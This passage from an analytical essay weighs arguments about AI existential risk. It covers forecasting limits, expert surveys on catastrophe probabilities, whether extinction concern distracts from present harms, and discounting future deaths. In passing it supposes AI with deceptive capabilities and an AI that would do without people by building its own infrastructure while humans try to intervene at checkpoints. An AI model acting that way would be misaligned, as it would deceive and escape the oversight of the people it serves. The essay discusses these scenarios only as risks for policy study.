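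For that harder task, Lazar proposes a limit he calls the technological horizon. The futures within it are those that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI systems and the society that will use them. If the AI is purely imaginary, almost anything could follow, and the only way to influence the outcome is to stop research. If the society is imaginary too, the outcome is even more uncertain.

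Inside the horizon, Lazar asks what hazards and opportunities would arise if a plausible extension of today's systems gained a particular ability under today's institutions, rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. AI agents may stall for years, match a competent person at a computer or go far beyond one. If capable agents arrive in an economy dominated by a few large platforms, they will tend to concentrate power further. Nordmann's charge of foreshortening does not apply to this claim, because it does not assume that capable agents will arrive.

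### Does superintelligence lie inside the horizon?

Lazar considers this question for "transformative AI", meaning AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every part of society and has abilities that are hard to foresee in detail. His two tests are whether it will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when it arrives. He answers yes to both because he sees a real prospect that it will come within a decade, in which case today's leading companies will probably build it, using designs related to current ones.

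Both answers are weaker for superintelligence. If it comes through recursive self-improvement, perhaps over many generations of systems, the last systems might have little in common with the first. The world might also change a great deal in the meantime, since systems that can do AI research could presumably do many other jobs too. Even Lazar's case is somewhat strained, because he defines transformative AI partly by how hard it is to foresee and the horizon by what people can understand.

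People seem able to know enough about the approach to superintelligence to act on it, but mostly not about the aftermath. They can already study which companies are trying to build it, how those companies train and test their models, and who could make them stop. They can't say much about what a mind far better than their own would do, so detailed stories about that deserve little weight. Prevention depends mainly on knowledge of the approach. One of Lazar's more cautious methods needs no forecast. He takes a company's stated aim and asks whether the company has considered how a democracy would control the result. If it hasn't, people have a reason to oppose the project now.

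### How much evidence high stakes require

Huw Price gives another argument against the third premise. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* he argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning gives the same result. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, the precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C divided by L. If the loss is a thousand times larger and the cost is the same, the probability needed to justify the precaution is a thousand times smaller.

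Institutions already decide how much evidence they need by considering which mistake would be worse. An emergency department admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts require strong evidence because they fear convicting the innocent. Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger* as a warning. It exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold would damage its seals. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a safety standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which is about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

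The aviation figure is a poor guide, since it is a rate per flight and the world would develop superintelligence only once. But the argument doesn't depend on an exact threshold. Even if Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be 0.1%, which is ten thousand times the aviation figure.

Price responds to the objection that nobody has solid probabilities for AI by pointing out that risk managers often have only rough expert judgements and must decide anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection is that a sufficiently enormous imaginary disaster could justify any precaution. Price considers this a reasonable worry in general but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Here his argument relies on expert estimates, which Bareis and colleagues distrust. His principle sets a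 threshold for action but doesn't establish whether AI meets it.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues raised the second objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), comparing the concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. They wrote that anyone who really accepted such reasoning would stop all AI research or bomb the data centres. This argument works against someone who treats the loss as infinite. If the loss is very large but finite, the drawbacks of the precaution still count, so a small probability may justify research and inspections without coming close to justifying bombs. Richards and colleagues support some research into unlikely extinction events but object to making AI extinction a global priority, so the disagreement is narrower than the comparison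 with Pascal suggests.

They also expected some warning, because an AI that wanted to do without people would first need automated mines, power stations and chip factories, and people could intervene at each "checkpoint" along the way. Factories are hard to hide, but gains in ability can be harder to track. METR measures what AI agents can do on their own, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes how its expanded set of test tasks was already nearly saturated, so that it needed longer tasks to measure stronger models. Even with good measurements, anyone waiting for a checkpoint would face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late.

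### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The largest recent attempt to supply the missing probabilities is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, from discrimination to misalignment. For each risk in their own field, the experts estimated the likelihood of five levels of harm by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, by spreading 100 points across the levels.

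The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. In a second scenario, with "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, both estimates fell to about 12%. Three other risks stayed above 10%: concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

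An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Because these harms are so different, the headline result is not an 18-fold warning of mass death. A single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, and Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already did more damage than that every year. This helps to explain how false information could get a 12.8% chance of catastrophe.

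No one can combine the risks into a single figure either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But the risks overlap, since an AI-designed virus could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The study did not collect a combined estimate, and its results are consistent with any overall chance from 21.5% upwards.

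The figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the average is about 10%, although nine of the ten think the chance is tiny. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They specialized in that risk but had no proven record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The percentages are therefore the beliefs of engaged specialists and should not be read like accident statistics, but they are a reason to investigate these risks.

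### When forecasters expect human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, so the two surveys seem at first to contradict each other. The institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the superforecasters qualified through accurate predictions, mostly in geopolitical tournaments. Their record is better than most experts', but it doesn't cover forecasting AI decades ahead.

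In April and May 2026 the panel considered a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, while the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' chances must be multiplied by 80%, which gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s.

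This question is about what AI can do, whereas the Delphi question was about the damage it causes. Criminals could do $100 billion of damage with systems that fall far short of the milestone, and a system could reach the milestone without killing anyone. So a person can consistently expect a catastrophe of the Delphi kind before 2030 and human-level AI only around 2050. Neither question was about superintelligence or extinction.

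The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) offers a closer comparison. In May and June, the same panel answered its questions about harm.

| Survey | What would have to happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | September 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
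| Forecasting Research Institute, harm | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | 62% (median expert), 70% (median superforecaster) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm | AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm | The same | 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid (median expert) |
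| Forecasting Research Institute, ability | Most of the panel agrees that AI has reached the milestone | Before 2100 | 80% (median expert) |

Most of the gap between 21.5% and 0.08% comes from the thresholds. Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, several hundred times the Delphi study's threshold of one million. But some real disagreement probably remains. The panel gave a one in four chance that the smaller event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance overall of it happening by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for one risk alone, with a much higher threshold for deaths and slightly less time. The difference might come from the intangible harms, which only the Delphi study counted, or from losses that build up over several years without any single event, or the Delphi experts may be more pessimistic.

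Forecasts of ability have also shifted. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters. Most of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, while all who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved the group's own dates slightly earlier again. Its milestone is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. This is much narrower than matching professionals in every office job, so its dates should not be compared with 2050 either.

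AI nearly reached one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey had even closed. In the survey that produced the 2050 date, the institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One fast result does not show that the 2050 date is later than it should be, since software tasks are easier to measure and to train on than most professional work. But the same forecast also gives a one in five chance by 2039, which matters to anyone who treats 2050 as a reason to wait.

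## Does concern about future catastrophe distract from present harms?

The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. If so, even a forecast worth acting on can do damage, by drawing effort away from injuries that people could prevent today. Critics have made the argument since at least 2016, and several journalists revived it within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation. The claim is causal, so evidence can count for or against it, but for years people on both sides mostly asserted their view without collecting any.

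### Four alleged effects

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blogs. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
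- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist later.

The next premise is that if talk of future catastrophe has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI does today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. They find the argument largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they have a side in this dispute, but their questions are fair.

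Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains the growth in both investment and fear. Richard Seymour disagrees in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Coxon doesn't fit this description well. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, he said that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and express more fear in private, whereas people using fear to attract investment would do the opposite.

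The distraction argument can hold without a cynical motive, because a sincere warning could also attract investors. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale warned of "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so this is poor evidence of a sales pitch, but it does show that a company can issue such a warning while asking the public for money. Nobody has shown that investors pay more because of such warnings.

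Executives are also prominent in discussions of AI policy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction too, and that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, dominated policy discussions while playing risks down. Philip Ball's complaint in Prospect is about whom the public treats as an expert, so a list of signatories does not answer it. He thinks journalists assume that the people who make the technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar complaint there, that news coverage ignores critics or puts them in a "sceptics box". People who build a model learn how it behaves, but they learn much less about how governments, armies and markets would respond to it, which a forecast of extinction also depends on.

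The claim about self-regulation has become harder to assess. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown after Coxon resigned. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of the opposite, spreading fear to obtain regulation. Companies would struggle to use the same fear both to avoid regulation and to obtain it, unless they wanted strict rules for future systems and loose rules for the products they already sell.

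Many critics suspect that concern about future catastrophe distracts from present harms. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that superintelligence would be a convenient subject for a company because its profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. The risk therefore costs the company nothing in the near term, whereas rules on emotional manipulation or energy use might.

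Swoboda and colleagues answer that frightening the public would be a risky strategy for AI companies, because frightened politicians regulate. The US government's interventions over OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 give this argument some support. Their evidence that companies do not frame discussion around the future is weaker. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called his company's historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company can fix an embarrassing product and still talk to lawmakers mainly about future ones.

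As for politicians, Swoboda and colleagues cite California's governor, who in 2024 signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One governor's choices are weak evidence about legislators elsewhere, and he made them two years before the rush of proposals that followed Coxon's resignation.

### Whether one concern must displace the other

All four effects could be real without reducing the attention that present harms receive, so the argument depends on its linking premise. Swoboda and colleagues reject that premise because one cause can gain attention or money without another losing it. For example, people who start worrying about extinction may then ask what else AI could do wrong.

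Loi and colleagues accept that work on the two kinds of risk could in theory be complementary, but they conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other". The overriding framework is longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. Longtermists multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. If that number is a trillion, lowering the probability by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation, which is more than any reform of hiring software could achieve. Human rights carry even less weight in such a calculation, because nobody knows what number to put on a violation of someone's dignity. Present harms would therefore always rank below extinction risk, however strong the evidence for them.

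This makes the linking premise much more plausible, but only where people who reason this way control money or policy. Many people fear extinction for other reasons. Anyone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction has reason to worry without counting future generations, since it implies at least 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. Disagreement with such a person is about the estimate.

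The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* describes a different kind of distraction, in which people forget who is to blame. It argues that speculation about AI that escapes control helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys. Its main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham also reported that a program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked those people so that the army could bomb them once they had gone home to their families. The danger came from what commanders wanted, so research on keeping AI under human control would not have helped the victims.

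The example shows that a person can worry about AI and overlook one of the worst things people do with it, but not that fear of extinction caused the oversight. *The Nation* does not ask readers to choose between present harms and future risks. It says the researchers' fears cannot be completely dismissed, and it calls on governments to nationalise AI companies and set up an international system against proliferation.

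Calling concern about extinction a "distraction" also assumes that it takes more attention from present harms than the danger justifies, which is part of what critics need to show. A fire alarm interrupts a meeting, but nobody calls it a distraction if the building is on fire. If the chance of extinction is negligible, time spent on it is wasted even when none of that time would have gone to present harms. If the chance is several per cent, people should probably divert some effort to it. Critics therefore have to argue about the size of the danger, which the distraction argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

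Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some trade-offs, but they doubt that the distraction is significant. A developer worried about bias might spend money on removing prejudiced and abusive text from its training data, which a developer worried about superintelligence might consider useless. Whether the distraction is significant depends on how large such trade-offs are.

### What 10,800 people thought after reading headlines

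The most direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within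 ten years, and how great their impact would be.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would seem true by chance.

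| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not compared | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not compared | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1–10 | not compared | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks, 1–10 | not compared | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

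The headlines made people take existential risks more seriously. In Study 1, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. The evidence for this second effect was weaker in Study 3.

One result favours the critics, but it did not recur in a study with more participants. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate ones 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value 0.001 above the usual threshold for significance. One possible reason is that a biased loan decision looks minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. Study 3, the larger study, found a small change in the other direction. Its unadjusted p-value was 0.45, which implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is well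 outside that range.

The most likely explanation is that the Study 2 result was a fluke, but either of two differences between the studies might have mattered. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while those in Study 3 were American. Each person in Study 2 also rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They provide much less evidence on whether concern about extinction diverts money, news coverage or legislators' attention from those problems. Survey participants can rate both extinction and bias as serious, but an editor has to choose one lead story and a foundation has to divide a limited budget. The participants also saw only five headlines on one occasion, while critics object to years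 of repeated coverage.

How much people worry about an issue when asked differs from how readily they think of it unprompted. Many Americans tell pollsters that AI concerns them, but when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem, only about half a percent name AI or advances in computing. The experiments measured how much people worry when asked, but politicians probably respond more to the concerns people raise unprompted.

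Some critics also describe a mechanism that barely involves the public. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) described how AI safety organisations build their field by moving people, money and research towards it and by advising students on careers. More and more newcomers had no connection with longtermism, but they still had to pass through institutions that longtermists had shaped. If this changes what researchers work on, it does so through individual jobs and grants, which a survey of the general public would not detect.

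### Where the money and the researchers went

Loi and colleagues say that longtermist ideas attract "outsized resources". They point to Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker with roots in the effective altruism movement, which had directed $336 million to AI safety, according to a 2023 overview. They also looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025, and saw substantial hiring for what they considered speculative scenarios and fewer research posts on AI's effects on society. However, they describe this as a qualitative inspection and did not publish a count.

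The $336 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety is evidence of distraction only if there is reason to believe the money would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms from AI. Open Philanthropy might have spent it on pandemics or on something else entirely.

Not all money for AI safety goes to preventing extinction. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports on a review of 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies for engineering and security problems. Kasirzadeh still objects to how much extinction dominates public discussion, because this focus sidelines the engineers already fixing unreliable systems and could make practical lawmakers suspect that the concerns are science fiction. If Kasirzadeh is right, the focus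 on extinction harms much of AI safety research as well as AI ethics.

Changes in funding over time are better evidence than totals. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a review from late 2023, whose author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction. The review found that warnings about extinction earlier that year had not obviously hurt organisations concerned with present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

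The review's author also used a simple statistical model of Google searches. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, slightly less in copyright, and no detectable change for most other topics. The author called this weak evidence because other events could have driven both kinds of search. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so the money awarded in August may reflect what they thought before the warnings. The review was written too early to cover later years.

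Existential risk seems to have crowded out present harms at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to it. Ahmed complained that the summit's idea of safety left out people who had lost state benefits through AI errors or been refused asylum because of a bad machine translation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally discuss global problems, just as climate summits give priority to warming over local air pollution. This is a reasonable defence of one summit, but it is weaker if the domestic bodies that are supposed to handle the other harms take their priorities from the summit.

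Loi and colleagues describe one way priorities spread. A fellowship that Open Philanthropy funded placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement gave people with a particular view of AI access to a powerful office. This does not show that Heinrich neglected any present harm as a result.

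Counting papers is a rough way to check whether one field has shrunk while the other grew. Among the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected from 2020 to 2025, 2,874 used only safety terms and 2,959 used only ethics terms. The counts are nearly equal partly because the sample included two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart the two groups of researchers are, using a network that links people who have written a paper together. They could connect only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers within five links, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, compared with 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people, and the split between safety and ethics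 adds only a little to that.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction argument is one cause of this separation, along with engineers' complaint that calls for justice are too vague to build into software. They did not test either explanation. It is also unclear whether the separation supports the distraction argument. If safety and ethics researchers have different funders, departments and conferences, as Roytburg and Miller say, a grant to one group is less likely to come directly out of the other's budget.

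Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide between AI safety and AI ethics as a struggle over scarce attention and funding, but one of their results seems to weaken the claim that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. They compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year and found that safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers, but not the reverse. If fear of extinction were setting the agenda for everyone, we would expect ethics papers to become more like safety papers. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike, but this alone would not obviously explain why only the safety papers moved.

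### Coxon's warning and the summer's attacks

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made some headlines. Coxon's resignation in September, which offered a prediction but no new incident, drew orders of magnitude more attention, in the judgment of two computer scientists who reject such predictions. They did not publish a count, but other observers had the same impression. The *Los Angeles Times* found that almost every news site and cable programme had covered the story.

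The critics can reasonably say that a frightening forecast drew attention away from a documented danger. Two days after the resignation, Marcus wrote that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies had made the situation worse. The *Los Angeles Times* complained that such warnings distract from job losses and the environmental damage data centres cause.

But the July attack had received little coverage before Coxon said anything, so his warning cannot have caused the neglect. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one had done no known harm to ordinary people. People worried about extinction were themselves frustrated that the attack had not received more attention, because they considered it evidence for their case. The contrast therefore reflects what makes news more than it reflects competition between present and future harms.

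The attack may even have helped Coxon's warning to spread. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that earlier resignations over safety did not spread the same fear. He thinks Coxon's did because the attack and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs had convinced people outside the industry that AI might concern them, and because fear is the simplest story to tell.

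Some of the new attention then went to subjects that critics say the warnings obscure. TechCentral.ie's article begins with Coxon and goes on to the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's refusal to submit a model to British testers before release, and the electricity and water that data centres use. Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts saw the incidents already on record as grounds for tighter oversight rather than panic. *The Nation*'s article on Gaza also opens with Coxon, using the excitement about extinction to get readers to consider a present harm, even though the article argues that such excitement distracts from present harms.

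A handful of articles is too few to show how common this was. Someone could count stories about, say, data centres or biased software in the months before and after 8 September. If the number fell, the critics would have good evidence of distraction. If it rose, but by less than coverage of extinction did, the result would be harder to interpret, because present harms would have gained attention but made up a smaller share of the discussion. A smaller share probably matters little to newspaper readers, who can always read another article, but it matters more in a legislature, where committees have time for only a few bills on AI each year.

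Because so few people consider AI the most important problem, most of the new attention in September probably came from other subjects. Coverage of extinction could therefore have displaced a story about inflation or a war more easily than one about hiring software.

### The reverse charge

People worried about catastrophe sometimes make the reverse complaint, that present concerns crowd out preparation for it. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported that the term had grown to cover almost everything that could go wrong with software. The new US AI Safety Institute had a remit that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for more than a decade, wanted different names for preventing AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks use it to lend fairly. Others in the industry feared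 that conservatives would see all of AI safety as "woke AI" and reject protection against biological weapons along with diversity rules for image generators.

Those who make this charge need the same kind of evidence as the critics they oppose. They would have to show that an agency does less about weapons because it works on privacy, and pointing to the agency's broad remit is not enough.

There is good evidence from outside AI that societies neglect to prepare for disasters. A 2019 report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. In most countries, adequate preparation would have cost only a dollar or two per person per year. Since the 2009 influenza pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements, most of which governments never made. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only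 a fraction of what was needed. Voters seem to reward governments more for disaster relief than for preparation.

This supports the worry that preparation for an AI catastrophe will be neglected, but it doesn't show that campaigners against biased software are to blame. Governments that failed to prepare for pandemics were mostly not focused on protecting people from discrimination instead.

Using separate names, as Yudkowsky proposes, might reduce the rivalry, since each group could then ask for its own budget and defend its own record. But people who divide the work neatly can miss problems that involve both areas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of collaborations in which one side takes fairness, the other takes alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact.

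## Does a harm count for less because it comes later?

Governments that fail to prepare for pandemics behave as if a death in ten years mattered less than a death today. Economists often make a similar assumption openly when they discount, which means reducing the weight of a cost or benefit by a fixed percentage for every year until it happens. At 5% a year, $105 next year counts the same as $100 now. If deaths are discounted the same way, a catastrophe in the 2040s could matter less than the harms AI does today, even to people who agree on how likely it is.

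Discounting also shrinks some present harms. If hiring software wrongly rejects someone at 40, they may lose part of a pension that starts 25 years later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that loss counts for less than a third of its size.

### What goes into a discount rate

Only one of the usual reasons for discounting is that later harms matter less in themselves. Economists separate it from the effect of growing wealth with a formula that they trace to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked on the problem in 1928:

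discount rate = pure time preference + aversion to inequality × growth

Pure time preference means giving a harm less weight only because it happens later. Growth is the yearly rise in what the average person consumes. Aversion to inequality measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If it is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich; if it is 2, a quarter as much. In a growing economy, people now are poorer than people will be later, so a dollar does more good now. With pure time preference of 1%, aversion to inequality of 2 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%.

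Growing wealth accounts for four of those five percentage points. It is a good reason to discount money but not deaths, since a rich person who dies loses no less than a poor one. If a catastrophe left its survivors poorer than people are today, growth would be negative and the effect would reverse, so a dollar would do more good for them than for us.

Officials also discount because money can earn a return. At 5% a year, $100 becomes $265 in 20 years, which might then save more people than $100 would now. The return matters for deciding how to invest, but it doesn't make the people saved later any less important.

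Finally, the benefit may never arrive. A new dam won't help people if another disaster kills them first. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) describes a school of thought, running from Ramsey to the economist Nicholas Stern, that accepts this risk as the only justification for pure time preference. The paper favors including the risk in the project's expected payoff, as lenders do with the risk that a borrower defaults. That seems the safer method for AI too, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and then discounts it further because it may never happen counts the same doubt twice.

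*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a single discount rate can hide all these reasons, along with short-sightedness and the fear of dying. Two officials who both use 5% may therefore disagree about the reasons for it.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines how the fear of extinction affects how much people discount the future. In its model, a selfish person discounts by the yearly chance of dying plus the yearly chance of human extinction, say 1% plus 0.1%. A family that cares about its descendants and keeps a constant size discounts by only 0.1%, because children can replace a parent who dies but nobody survives extinction. People who come to believe extinction is more likely will therefore discount the future more and be less willing to invest in preventing it.

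Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk. But this exception covers most proposals about AI risk, since people propose safety measures that they expect to work. The paradox is more of a problem for long projects that an unrelated disaster could make pointless.

### Whether timing matters in itself

Ramsey thought pure time preference had no ethical defence. The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed, writing that a difference in timing is "in itself morally neutral". He accepted that remoteness in time roughly corresponds to things that do matter, but he thought the match was so rough that he wanted to abandon the discount rate. For example, if later effects are less certain, an analyst can assign them a lower probability directly. Parfit also pointed out that at 5% a year, one death next year outweighs more than a thousand deaths two centuries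 from now. The ratio is about 16,000, so a government that discounted deaths this way would let 15,000 people die in 200 years to save one person next year.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) says that moral philosophers almost universally reject pure time preference, which means giving a harm less weight only because it comes later. Economists are more divided. In a survey of discounting specialists cited in the paper, 38% agreed with a zero rate of pure time preference.

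One reply appeals to democracy: if most voters care less about the distant future, their government should too. This might settle what an elected government may do, but the voters could still be wrong, and many of the people affected cannot vote yet.

A better reply appeals to partiality. Most people think they may do more for their own children than for strangers, and perhaps a generation may likewise favour its contemporaries. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, argues that philosophers may have agreed on a zero rate because they neglected such reasons. He considers two objections from Parfit. The first is that partiality may allow a parent to give a treat to their own child and not to a stranger's, but gives no reason to discount grave harms. The second is that partiality doesn't fit a constant yearly percentage, since people may care less about their grandchildren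 than about their children, but hardly care less about strangers 900 years away than about those 800 years away.

Even if these objections fail, partiality gives little reason to discount a catastrophe in 20 years, because most of the people it would kill are already alive.

### Saving 1,000 people now or lowering a risk to 8 billion

Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. Policy A saves 1,000 lives now. Policy B lowers the chance that AI will kill 8 billion people 20 years from now from 1.0% to 0.9%. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points, multiplied by 8 billion people, averts 8 million expected deaths. The table shows what this figure becomes after discounting, and how it changes if the catastrophe is further off.

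| Discount rate per year | Catastrophe in 20 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 million | 8 million | 8 million |
| 1% | 6.6 million | 3 million | 1.1 million |
| 5% | 3 million | 61,000 | 460 |
| 7% | 2.1 million | 9,200 | 11 |

With a 20-year delay, Policy B is clearly better at all of these discount rates. Growiec and Prettner cite a far higher average rate of about 33% a year, from experiments on how individuals trade off present and future rewards. Even at that rate, Policy B would avert about 27,000 expected deaths after discounting.

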